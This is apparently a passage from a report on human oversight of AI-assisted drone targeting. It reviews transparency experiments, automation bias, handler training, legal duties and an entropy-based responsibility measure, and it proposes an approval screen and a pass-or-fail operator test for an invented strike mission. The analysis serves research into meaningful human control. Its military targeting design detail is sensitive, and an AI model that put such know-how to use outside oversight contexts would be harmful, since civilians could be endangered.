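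Chen and colleagues do not think an operator always needs all three levels. In an urgent situation, the proposed action and its likely outcome might be enough. In a review for Australia's defence research agency, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara (2017) pointed out that nobody had tested this. Most experiments add each level on top of the last, so they cannot show how well the third level, the likely outcome, works without the second, the reasons. For an attack, the designers should include the reasons anyway, because an operator who never saw them will struggle to justify the approval later.

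The model attaches uncertainty to predictions, at level 3, which fits this case poorly because the main uncertainty about the farm machine is what it is now. A designer who followed the model literally might show how likely the attack is to succeed but leave out how likely the vehicle is to be a target.

Chen and colleagues also do not expect transparency to increase trust. A screen that shows that software is unreliable should make people trust it less. When an experiment finds that people trusted a more transparent system more, that is a good result only if the system was reliable enough to justify the extra trust.

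### Experiments with teams of unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports a much-cited experiment in which participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, the software recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Every participant used three versions of the screen, with eight missions on each. One version showed only the plans, another added the reasons for them, and the fullest also showed uncertainty, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. In three of every eight missions, the first-choice plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

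Bhaskara gives the results for the two fuller screens and the differences from which the first row follows.

| The screen showed | Participants accepted the first plan when it was right | Participants rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing the reasons helped people with both kinds of decision. Showing the uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejecting wrong plans, which is what the operator needed to do with the farm machine. At these rates, people decided correctly about 68, 80 and 86 per cent of the time over the eight missions. Someone who accepted every first plan without looking would have been right in five of the eight, or 62.5 per cent, so people using the barest screen did only slightly better.

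Participants did not take longer to decide with the fuller screens or report a higher workload. They trusted the recommendations more with the fullest screen than with the barest.

These results are encouraging, but the supporting information on the screen was always accurate, and the wrong plans were wrong because of facts from elsewhere. In the invented mission, the mistake would be on the screen itself, which would list the tracks and raised frame as reasons for marking a harvester. The 81 per cent may therefore be too high for a drone that misidentifies what it sees. Even at that rate, an operator who received the 20 or so false alerts in the earlier example would approve about four of them.

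Later experiments show fairly consistently that giving reasons helps, but their results on showing uncertainty are mixed. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that performance rose when a similar screen showed more, but people seemed to find the screen less usable once it showed uncertainty. Mercado's participants, by contrast, had rated the fuller screens as more usable. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding uncertainty did not increase trust any further.

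Researchers have also tested a simulated robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) found that transparency affected people's awareness and trust but not their workload. Bhaskara describes an earlier experiment in which people understood this robot best when the screen showed its reasons and predicted outcomes. Showing uncertainty as well did not help further.

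*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examines how the amount of information given to people guiding a convoy affects their complacency when software suggests changes of route. According to Bhaskara's account of the group's 2016 results, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the screen gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, but the improvement disappeared when it also gave the age of the report, for example one hour. Participants made the fewest wrong acceptances with the reason-only screen, yet they trusted it less than the one with the added time and found it less usable than either of the others. A buyer who chose a screen by asking operators which one they liked might well have rejected the one that best prevented these errors.

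*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is a wider review of 17 experiments from several fields, about half of them military. Workload increased with transparency in only two. People responded faster with more transparency in some experiments, but slower or at the same speed in others. The results for situation awareness were also mixed, partly because of how researchers measured it. In one experiment, transparency improved people's answers to factual questions asked while the simulation was paused, but not their ratings of their own awareness. Factual questions are the better guide for a drone, since an operator can feel well informed while mistaking something else on the screen for a farm machine.

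Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other people without professional experience of the task, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176. One of the exceptions tested licensed operators in a nuclear control room, who responded faster to faults when the screens showed what the automation was doing to individual pieces of equipment. But when separate displays described an automated system that ran the whole plant, the operators detected fewer deviations. The two set-ups differed in more than where the information appeared, but the result is a good argument for showing a drone's reasons next to that drone on the screen instead of on a second monitor.

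### When several drones explain themselves at once

In most of these tasks, people dealt with one recommendation at a time. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied search-and-rescue missions in which several drones could change their behaviour at almost the same time. Their first design displayed a box of details on the screen whenever this happened. They showed recordings to 26 students familiar with small drones, and 83 per cent could not understand or check all the simultaneous events.

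The researchers then put a short label beside each drone on the map, giving an event and the drone's response to it, such as flying lower and slower because of mist. The screen added a larger box, with video frames as evidence, only when the drone's confidence fell below a set threshold. They tested this design with five recordings of about 90 seconds each. Seventy-eight online workers without drone experience each watched one, and seven people who worked with drones or flew them watched all five. The researchers paused each recording after an explanation and asked the viewers what was happening.

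In two of the recordings, one drone reported mist that did not exist while another began to follow a person. With short labels, 64 per cent of the online workers noticed both events and understood the responses. With the detailed boxes, 48 per cent did, and only 25 per cent recognised that the second drone had switched from searching to tracking. If the workers were spread evenly over the five recordings, the gap between 64 and 48 per cent is two or three people. This difference fits the students' reports of overload but is weak evidence by itself.

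Knowing what a drone is doing is also easier than noticing that it is wrong. In another recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person, and five of the seven experienced viewers believed it. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. That may be true, but the study could not establish it because there were no recordings without explanations for comparison.

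Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's rule of showing details only when confidence is low would have failed in the invented mission. The software gave the farm machine a score of 91 per cent, so the operator would have seen only the short label. They also recommend ranking explanations by the possible consequences of the action. That rule suits an armed drone better, and it means every request to attack should come with the full evidence, however confident the software is.

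### Dashboard or conversation

Designers can also keep the screen short by letting the operator ask questions. The August 2026 study *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* tested this with 57 participants, who needed experience with AI but not with flying drones. They were split into three equal groups, and each person checked the same 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones, 14 of which the software had judged correctly. One group saw only the software's verdicts, another could open charts on a dashboard, and the third asked questions of a language model that used the same analyses as the charts.

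| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Anyone who accepted all 20 verdicts would have scored 70 per cent, so the conversation was almost no better than blind acceptance. It also came closest to removing people's own judgement from the decision. Participants still rated the conversational explanations slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness and related qualities (4.10 against 3.90).

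The statistical tests compared all three groups together, so the differences between the dashboard and conversation groups are less certain than the differences between either of them and the group given no explanation. The task was also very different from targeting, since people audited alerts about computer intrusions after an incident, with no lives at immediate risk. An operator under time pressure might rely on fluent answers even more, or might have no time to ask questions, and we cannot tell which from this study.

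A sensible compromise would be to let operators type or speak questions about routes while the drone is searching. An operator might naturally ask "Why not through the valley?", and the planner can check the answer. For target identification, the screen should show pictures and recorded measurements directly, without generated text.

### What to show always, on request and as an alarm

Viewers in the 2021 study could correctly report about four details on average, and Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend limiting explanations to four pieces of information. What people remember from a stopped video is not quite the same as what they can use on a live screen, but four is a reasonable starting point. The mission drone's screen could always show these:

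- what the drone is doing and what it will do next
- how old the picture is
- which decision, if any, is waiting for the operator
- what the drone will do if the link fails now

The display should show the decision waiting for the operator because people can easily lose track of who is responsible for what. Bhaskara describes a model by the researcher Joseph Lyons in which the human and robot need a shared understanding of their roles. In this model, the robot also monitors the human for fatigue or distress and may recommend taking over, or simply take over. The mission's working agreement does not allow the drone to take over the approval of attacks.

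Details that help an operator investigate a doubt can wait until the operator asks for them. These include the weights behind a route, more training examples and the full list of conditions in the behaviour tree. But people ask only when something already seems wrong. An operator who believes the 91 per cent will not open the menu that would reveal the shadow, so the evidence for an identification has to appear with every request for approval.

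Alarms should be rarer still. A useful test is whether the operator has to act within seconds or lose the chance. A person appearing beside an approved vehicle passes this test. So does a sharp fall in the recogniser's score after the approval, which the working agreement has no rule for. A change in the weather usually doesn't pass. One of the experienced viewers in the 2021 study found the weather alerts confusing and unimportant. But when a drone needed manual control to avoid a crash, a blinking symbol and text appeared, and six of the seven noticed the problem.

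Every alarm, even a correct one, takes attention away from something else. Chen and colleagues warn that people stop relying on a system if many of its alarms are false. The designers could prevent this by making the alarm for a nearby person less sensitive, but it would then miss more people. Since a missed person may die and a false alarm usually wastes a few seconds, the designers should accept many false alarms from this alarm and remove less important ones elsewhere.

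### Changed intentions and old data

Only a quarter of the viewers recognised the switch from searching to tracking, although the screen showed it. A new word in a status line is easy to miss, particularly if the old one disappears. The mission drone's screen should show the old and new intentions together for a while: "Search stopped. Now following vehicle 3 because it matches the target profile." The old route could fade while the new one appears as a dashed line. Chen and colleagues describe a control screen that draws proposed routes as dashed lines and makes them solid once the operator has confirmed the plan. The mission drone chooses its own route, so a solid line on its screen could mean that the drone has begun to fly that route.

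If the screen highlighted every change of route this way, the operator would soon ignore the highlighting. The screen could show small detours only on the map and reserve the full message for a change of task or target. Any change that brings the drone closer to using force should stay on the screen until the operator acknowledges it.

When the link fails, the last picture may stay on the screen and look like a live one. Printing its age in the corner may not help, since in the convoy results adding the time of the report went along with more wrong acceptances, perhaps because people did not know what to conclude from it. Chen and colleagues describe a more promising approach, in which green, yellow and red showed how reliable each piece of information was, taking its age into account. Under heavy workload, performance fell less among people who had these colours than among those who did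 not.

For a vehicle, the screen can show directly what age means. If the vehicle can travel at speed *v*, then after *t* seconds it may be anywhere within a distance

*r* = *v* × *t*

of the place where the drone last saw it. At 30 km/h, *r* grows by about 8.3 m each second and reaches 333 m after the mission's 40 seconds of silence. The map could draw this as a growing circle. If the drone last saw the vehicle 800 m from the clinic's reference point, the circle would touch the 525 m limit after 33 seconds, and the operator would see that the vehicle might now be where the drone may not attack it. The circle exaggerates how far a parked vehicle is likely to have moved, so an operator may learn to discount it.

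The last picture should turn grey as soon as the link fails. The ground computer has the working agreement, so it can calculate what the drone should be doing, for example continuing an approved attack for another 25 seconds and then breaking off. It should draw this expected behaviour differently from anything the drone has reported, so that the operator doesn't mistake one for the other.

A new picture after a 40-second gap can also mislead the operator, who will assume that it shows the same vehicle as before. The screen should show the last picture before the failure next to the first one after it and list what the drone did in between. It should also block renewal of the approval until the operator confirms that both pictures show the same vehicle. This check takes several seconds at a busy moment, and the approval will sometimes expire before the operator finishes. That seems acceptable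 when the vehicle may have moved or been confused with another.

### Flight that reveals intent

The drone's movements can also show the operator where it is going. Roboticists call a movement legible if an observer can infer its goal early. Suppose two vehicles stand 300 m apart and the drone is 2 km away. The headings towards them differ by only about 9 degrees, which an operator could overlook on a map. If the drone first swings 200 m to the outer side of the vehicle it has chosen, the difference grows to about 20 degrees. The detour adds about 40 m, which takes less than two seconds at 25 m per second.

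If a drone shows its intentions by how it flies, the crew of an air-defence vehicle could read them too. Drawing the planned path on the operator's map is usually better because only the operator sees it. The evidence for showing paths this way is mostly favourable. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that people supervising unmanned aircraft had better awareness when the screen showed the past, present or planned flight path. However, Chen and colleagues cite an air-traffic study in which adding a projected path to a display of uncertainty did not significantly improve accuracy. These studies tested paths drawn on a screen, so they do not show whether operators would understand a drone better if it flew differently.

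The designers should probably reserve one movement for approved attacks. The drone could circle the vehicle at a distance until the operator approves the attack, and only then turn in and line up. If it lined up without approval, the operator would see from the map that something was wrong, even if the status line still showed "observing", and could order it away. This would make attacks slower. If lining up takes 15 seconds, only 45 of the approval's 60 seconds remain for everything else, and an enemy who has learned the pattern knows that a circling drone will not fire immediately. The operator also cannot see the movement during a lost link, so the reserved manoeuvre gives no protection in the 40 seconds when it is most needed.

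### The approval screen

A poor approval screen for the invented mission would show a still picture, the words "Air-defence vehicle, 91%" and a large button marked "Approve". It would not show the operator any alternatives or tell them what would happen if they pressed the button.

Suppose the software gives 8 of the other 9 per cent of its score to "farm machine" and 1 to everything else, and that the other vehicles in the area are as mixed as those in the test set. If one vehicle in 50 is a target, the 17 per cent chance of an air-defence vehicle leaves 74 per cent for a farm machine and 9 for something else, so the software's second choice is the most likely answer. If one vehicle in ten is a target, an air-defence vehicle is more likely than a farm machine, by 53 per cent to 42. The screen therefore needs to show both identifications, each with a range of probabilities.

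| Part of the screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Picture | Live video, less than one second old. "Seen from the front only. Rear not visible." |
| Identification | "Farm machine: 74 in 100 (42 to 85). Air-defence vehicle: 17 in 100 (5 to 53)." A reference photograph of each, taken from a similar angle |
| Surroundings | "Clinic 1,900 m away. No people visible. Area behind the shed not visible." |
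| If approved | "Attack in about 20 seconds. Approval lasts 60 seconds. If the link fails, the attack continues until then and you cannot stop it." |
| Choices | "Look from behind", "Not a target", "Approve this vehicle" |

Each identification would also have a bar, with a lighter section showing the range, because Chen and colleagues conclude that people compare uncertain values more easily in graphic form. They also recommend presenting military outcomes as the chance of success instead of failure, since people tend to take greater risks to avoid a loss. That advice suits a choice between supply routes, but here a chance of "success" alone would not show the operator that the vehicle might be a farmer's, so the screen lists both things the vehicle might be.

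Hiding the software's label until the operator had entered an identification would achieve little here, because the drone marks only vehicles that match the target profile, so the mark already reveals the label. Instead, the operator chooses between two named possibilities, which the screen presents equally. No button is selected in advance, and "Look from behind" is listed first because it is usually the best response to a picture that shows only one side. The second look may take 40 seconds and expose the drone to fire. If the vehicle is about to shoot at an aircraft, the operator may reasonably decide not to wait.

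No experiment has tested this particular screen. Even with better graphics, it could show only the vehicle types that developers trained the software to recognise. If they never included farm machines, the second line might read "lorry", and an operator who can see tracks would dismiss the lorry and feel more confident about the air-defence vehicle. Before the flight, the commander's staff should therefore compare the software's list of vehicle types with what people drive in the search area.

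## Training operators and testing whether their judgement counts

Even if the software's list covers every type of vehicle in the search area, the operator has to notice when the software picks the wrong type. Researchers disagree about whether on-screen explanations or long practice with the drone does more to help operators notice these errors.

### Wood's case for training over explanation

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that explanations of AI decisions mainly help the engineers who design and repair the software, while the people who use it in combat depend on training and close teamwork with the machine.

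1. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. A missile that homes in on radar emissions follows a simple rule, and soldiers can use it responsibly if they know when it works and when it doesn't.
2. Where weapons do contain AI, it is often simple enough to understand already. Some of the rest is opaque only in tasks where targeting mistakes are unlikely, such as a dogfight between jets.
3. If nobody supervises a weapon during its mission, nobody can read its explanations then. Explanations prepared beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light, so they would be either too long or incomplete.
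4. If an operator does supervise, a short explanation may omit the factor behind a mistake, and a full one takes too long to read in combat.
5. Explanations may persuade an army that anyone with general training can run the system. They then become a box to tick, and the army neglects training on the particular machine.
6. People can predict behaviour without explanations. A dog's handler usually knows better than an animal psychologist when that dog will misbehave.

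The first two premises are true of many weapons but do not help with the mission drone, whose recogniser is opaque in the task where mistakes can kill people. The third premise applies to the drone only during the 40 seconds when it has no link.

Wood supports the fourth premise with an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Two heat maps of one photograph of an animal looked almost the same, although one showed the evidence for a husky and the other the evidence for a flute. Such a map would not help an operator. But the premise depends on how people perform with particular screens, and in the display experiments described earlier, reasons often helped people reject wrong plans. The fifth premise, a prediction about armies, seems plausible, though Wood does not name an army that has cut training for this reason.

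Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by the family Labrador, including one that means food is near and the dog needs a leash at once. A written description such as "faster than usual" would not help a stranger much, because a stranger doesn't know what is usual. An operator who has watched the drone mark vehicles for months may similarly sense that a marking came too quickly or at an odd angle.

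Wood's main historical case is less convincing. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Wood blames poor teamwork between crew and machine, and quotes an account in which the crew trusted the ship's combat system too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, say that the system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected that identification. Wood's account would call for training crews to doubt the machine more, whereas this one would call for training them to doubt it less.

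### Operators as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that armies prepare operators of opaque systems to be "handlers", modelled on the soldiers who work with combat assault dogs. Handlers would stay with one system for its whole life.

The handler joins while developers are still training the software, and learns what data they use, what mistakes the software makes and how developers correct them. The handler also tries to trick or break the software. On a mission, the handler decides whether using the system would be lawful in the circumstances, can refuse to use it, and is responsible for what it does. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find faults and has a say in any retraining.

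For the mission drone, the attempts to break the software may be the most valuable part. A handler who drove a harvester around a test field at different times of day might well have found that the recogniser marked it only when the sun was low. The developers could then have fixed the fault, or the commander could have scheduled the flight for noon.

Wood acknowledges that software differs from a dog in several ways. A networked fault can spread to many drones at once, and an enemy can corrupt the training data. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, although the robot was meant to spare soldiers such risks. One suggested remedy is to let the handler bond with the software and treat the aircraft as expendable.

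Another difference, which may matter more in practice, is that a dog changes slowly, whereas a software update can replace the recogniser overnight. The handler's sense of where it fails may then be out of date without the handler knowing. The unit would have to retrain handlers after each significant update, as if they had been given a new dog. Armies may also lack the time for operators to spend months with the developers. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, and a unit like that cannot wait months for replacements.

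Making the handler responsible for everything the system does is fair only if the handler had a real chance to learn its faults. If the developer withheld the results on farmland, the proposal would produce another moral crumple zone. Wood also wants handlers to have reliable "gut feelings", because such feelings are quick. A forum can assess these feelings only indirectly, by checking how often the handler's past predictions about the drone came true.

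Wood is more open to explanations in the 2026 paper than in the earlier one. Wood now says they could help a handler who already knows the system well, but could also create a false sense of security and dull the handler's intuition. Only thorough experiments with real teams, with and without explanations, can settle the question.

### The legal case for explanation

Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that armies should make explainable AI a priority again. Under the law of war, whether an attack was lawful often depends on the reasons the people responsible can give for it.

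Sullivan examines the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. For distinction, commanders must judge honestly and reasonably from the facts available, and they can hardly judge facts hidden inside the software. This duty is hardest to meet when a civilian may be taking a direct part in the fighting, because the law has no settled definition of direct participation. For proportionality, Germany holds that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. If software weighed that advantage against civilian harm without showing how, the commander would lose control of a judgement that the law assigns to people. For precaution, commanders must verify the target, and Sullivan doubts they can do this without knowing what information led to the recommendation and how much weight it had.

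This shows that commanders need reasons, but the reasons need not explain the network. Suppose the operator of the mission drone says, "I saw the radar mast from two sides, and we traced radar signals to the vehicle." That is a good justification even if nobody knows why the software marked the vehicle. "The software gave it 91 per cent" is a poor one. "Markings like this one were right 95 times out of 100 over this kind of ground" falls in between, because it is evidence about the reliability of a source, like an informant's track record, but not about this particular vehicle.

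Sullivan's argument is therefore strongest when the operator has no other evidence. For example, software might label someone a fighter after combining phone records, movements and contacts that no operator could review, and nobody could check that label without seeing the reasons for it. The argument is also strong when the decision can wait, because people then have time to read and question the reasons.

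Wood's argument is stronger when the target has a simple signature, when there are only seconds to act, or when the same crew uses the same system over familiar ground. A gunner defending a base against incoming missiles gains little from reading a paragraph about each one, but does need to know beforehand under what conditions the system confuses a missile with an airliner.

The mission drone's task has some features of both situations. Its target is a parked vehicle, so the operator usually has time to compare the software's reasons with the picture. But the operator will recognise a bad reason more readily after seeing the drone make the same mistake in training. An army with a limited budget may still have to choose whether to improve the software's explanations or the training first, which requires measuring how well its operators decide.

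### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an operator approves an attack on a farm machine because the software marked it as a target. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning, as when an operator overlooks a child near a vehicle. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the person's own judgement.

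More accurate software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more errors from automation bias when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is understandable, since checking seems pointless after a thousand correct answers. Operators therefore still need to be tested even when the recognition software improves.

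The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Rejecting a marking on the approval screen should therefore take no more clicks than approving it. If "Not a target" opens a form with five questions, some tired operators will approve the marking to avoid filling it in.

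Evidence of automation bias is weaker for experts doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the few studies that found bias under those conditions found much weaker signs of it. A test with students may therefore exaggerate the problem, though an expert at the end of a night shift may have as much reason to hurry as an online worker.

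The experiment by Kahn and colleagues offers some evidence on how future officers use algorithmic advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point identified military targets, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, chosen for similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and relied on the algorithm more appropriately.

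This fits the view that military education helps, but the researchers say they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and only 45 per cent of the invited cadets completed the survey, so participants may have been unusually interested or careful. Cadets also have not yet spent months approving correct markings. The experiment tested advice rather than explanations, so its results do not show whether Wood or Sullivan is right.

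### Planting wrong recommendations

The most direct way to test for automation bias is to give operators some recommendations that the testers know are wrong and count how many the operators reject. The testers also have to count how many correct ones they accept, because an operator who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

The two counts have to stay separate. Suppose two operators have the following results.

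| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Approves when the software is right | 98% | 88% |
| Approves when the software is wrong | 90% | 20% |
| Correct decisions if 95% of markings are right | 94% | 88% |
| Correct decisions if 50% of markings are right | 54% | 84% |

Operator A hardly notices whether the software is right, but still scores higher overall than operator B in a test where the software is rarely wrong. By the earlier estimate, about half of the alerts on the mission would be wrong, and B does far better in those conditions. An army that reported only overall accuracy from an easy test could therefore send the wrong person.

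### The shoot-or-hold experiments

Australian researchers used planted errors to test whether on-screen labels change decisions to fire. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues report two rounds of experiments from 2024 with trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, with 54 participants in the first round and 27 others in the second.

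Each participant played a gunner with a remotely controlled weapon, protecting colleagues from 500 m away. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and either clicked to shoot the person who appeared or let the clip run out. In one series the person carried a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothing. In the other, a man or woman carried a gun or a phone. The screen showed a correct label, a wrong label or no label. For the second round the researchers darkened and blurred the clips because they suspected the first set were too clear for labels to matter.

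Participants decided correctly in 77.6 per cent of cases with the clear clips and 69.4 per cent with the blurred ones. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. The object the person carried mattered far more. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision about a person in military clothing with a wrong label in the clear clips was 94 per cent if the person carried a rifle. It was only 32 per cent if the person carried the camera, which had an unusual shape, so most participants would have shot that person.

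Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that participants hesitated to fire. They report 68.9 per cent correct decisions for shooting and 96.1 per cent for holding fire in the clear clips. These figures make more sense as the percentages of shots and of decisions to hold fire that were correct. Participants must then have fired in about two thirds of the clips to match the overall 77.6 per cent. Only about half the clips showed a weapon, so participants seem to have been more hasty than hesitant.

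This does not show that labels are harmless. With 27 people, the second round had only about 54 decisions for each kind of label in each series. For the rifle in the blurred clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with none. Even that 17-point gap was not statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a real effect of a similar size.

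The labels were also wrong as often as they were right, so it made sense to ignore them. Many participants said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Operators whose software has been right all month may behave quite differently. Several participants also felt no urgency, so they would have had more time to rely on their own eyes.

The experiments show that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Participants overwhelmingly believed they had decided correctly even when they had not, and they were more confident with the blurred clips than with the clear ones. Asking operators whether they feel able to catch the software's mistakes therefore cannot replace testing whether they can.

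### How much does the operator contribute?

Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose a way to quantify how much a person contributes to decisions made jointly with a machine. They call it a measure of responsibility, but they mean only causal responsibility (the person's actual influence on the outcome), not blame.

The measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For an outcome with probabilities *p*, the entropy is

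*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Let *Y* be the software's advice and *X* the operator's decision, which the weapon then carries out. In this case the formula in Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, becomes

*R* = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*)

*H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the advice is known, and *H*(*X*,*Y*) is the uncertainty about the decision and the advice together. *R* is 0 if the advice completely determines the decision and 1 if the decision is independent of the advice.

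Suppose the software advises "attack" and "hold" equally often, and the operator departs from each kind of advice 5 per cent of the time. Advice and decisions are then both evenly split, so *H*(*Y*) and *H*(*X*) are each 1 bit. The four combinations of advice and decision have probabilities of 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025, which gives *H*(*X*,*Y*) ≈ 1.29 bits. The operator therefore contributes

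*R* ≈ (1.29 − 1) / 1 = 0.29

of the outcome's uncertainty. For an operator who departs 20 per cent of the time, the joint entropy is about 1.72 bits and *R* is about 0.72. Four times as many departures produce only two and a half times the score.

The model shows why requiring a human to approve each attack may achieve little. In Douer and Meyer's numerical example, when the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, *R* falls below 0.2 even though the person always makes the final decision. They conclude that people contribute significantly only if they add something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information. Their example assumes that the person and the machine observe unrelated properties of the object. The mission's operator and recogniser share a camera, so the operator may add even less.

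A serious objection is that *R* measures how independent an operator's decisions are from the recommendations, not how good they are. A careful operator who checks every recommendation and rightly agrees with all of them scores 0, the same as one who approves them all without looking. An operator who tosses a coin scores 1, while one who always does the opposite of the advice scores 0, because the advice still determines the decision.

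Douer and Meyer's own paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), provides some evidence for this objection. In two laboratory experiments, the model's predictions correlated strongly with people's actual contribution and with their own sense of it. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system to help them. They relied on the system too little, which made their decisions worse but raised their measured contribution above what it would have been with the best use of its advice.

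The earlier estimate for the mission shows the problem too. Out of 1,000 vehicles, the drone marks 39, of which 19 are real targets. A perfect operator approves those 19 and rejects the other 20. If the operator cannot attack unmarked vehicles, *R* is about 0.29. The operator in the first example gets the same score by departing from the advice 5 per cent of the time, even if those departures are random.

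The measure is still useful as a warning. If an operator scores 0 in a test that includes 20 wrong markings, the operator's approval changed nothing, and a careful operator would have scored higher. A commander could also use the measure before buying a system, to see whether the planned role leaves the operator any influence. It should not be used to decide how much blame an operator deserves. Douer and Meyer hope it may influence how the law treats people who had little real control, which is reasonable where the design caused the low score. But an operator who never looks at the picture also scores low, and that score should not excuse them.

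### When approval becomes a formality

Douer and Meyer's model does not include time, although an operator who could catch a mistake in two minutes may miss it in ten seconds. There can also be many targets to check. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week in video from drones and other cameras. People still validate the targets and decide which to attack.

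Spread evenly over a week, 12,000 identifications amount to about one every 50 seconds. An analyst who spends two minutes on each and works 40 hours a week can check 1,200, so checking them all would take ten analysts doing nothing else. At five minutes each, it would take 25. Three analysts working the same hours without breaks would have about 36 seconds for each identification. Whether analysts can check identifications properly therefore depends on how many analysts Ukraine assigns and how many of the identifications lead to a request for an attack.

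The article warns that exhausted staff may "rubber-stamp" recommendations they cannot properly review, but it reports no measurements of this in Ukraine. It says observers have already seen it elsewhere, including in Gaza, though the Gaza example is disputed. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets from the Lavender system were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the levels of confidence commanders had accepted. If so, testing only the operators would have missed the most important decision, which was the commanders' choice of confidence level.

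Ukraine no longer requires a person to approve each interception by some defensive weapons. One is the Octopus interceptor, which can detect and destroy incoming Russian drones without that approval, according to an article in The Cipher Brief. The article's case is that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths. This argument is strong when the targets are uncrewed aircraft and a delay of seconds can let one through, but much weaker when the target is a parked vehicle that may belong to a farmer.

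Where approval can't be meaningful, an army should say so and make the commander answer for the rules under which the weapon acts. It is worse to keep an approval button when operators have no time to consider each attack, because the record will then show that an operator approved an attack they couldn't judge. For the mission drone, the commander can avoid this by limiting how many vehicles the drone may present to the operator for approval in an hour. Some real targets will escape, but the operator will have time to look at the others.

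### A pass-or-fail test for the invented mission

The operators who will fly the mission should take the test, using the final software and the actual approval screen. The test team films vehicles on similar farmland, from the front and from behind, in the same season and at several times of day. An operator who asks to look from behind gets that view after 40 seconds, as in flight. The test should present marked vehicles at the fastest pace the commander intends to allow, which here is one every two minutes.

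| Test | What the operator does | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong markings | Decides on 100 marked vehicles that are not targets, mixed at random with 100 that are | Approves no more than 1 of the 100 |
| Right markings | Decides on the 100 real targets in the same series | Approves at least 80 |
| Prediction | Says whether the software will mark each of 50 new vehicles, about half of which it does mark | Is right at least 40 times |
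| Reasons | Writes one sentence to justify each of 20 approvals, chosen at random afterwards | Names a fact visible at the time, other than the software's label or score, in at least 18 |
| Lost link | Says what the drone will do in each of 20 simulated link failures | Is right every time |

The test allows only one wrong approval because the consequences of a wrong approval are severe. An operator with a 5 per cent error rate would approve about one wrong target for every 39 alerts in the earlier estimate, and has about a 4 per cent chance of passing the first test. An operator with a 1 per cent error rate has about a 74 per cent chance, so roughly one in four operators this good would fail. A longer test would be fairer to them, but 200 vehicles already take 6 hours and 40 minutes, which the unit should spread over several days.

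The prediction test measures the familiarity that Wood has in mind, and the written reasons show whether the operator could give the kind of account that Sullivan expects. Operators should write their reasons before they learn the correct answers, because afterwards it is easy to remember doubts they didn't have. To find out whether the drone's explanations help, the team can hide them for half the vehicles and compare the number of wrong approvals with and without them across all operators. If there are more with the explanations, the screen fails even if some operators pass.

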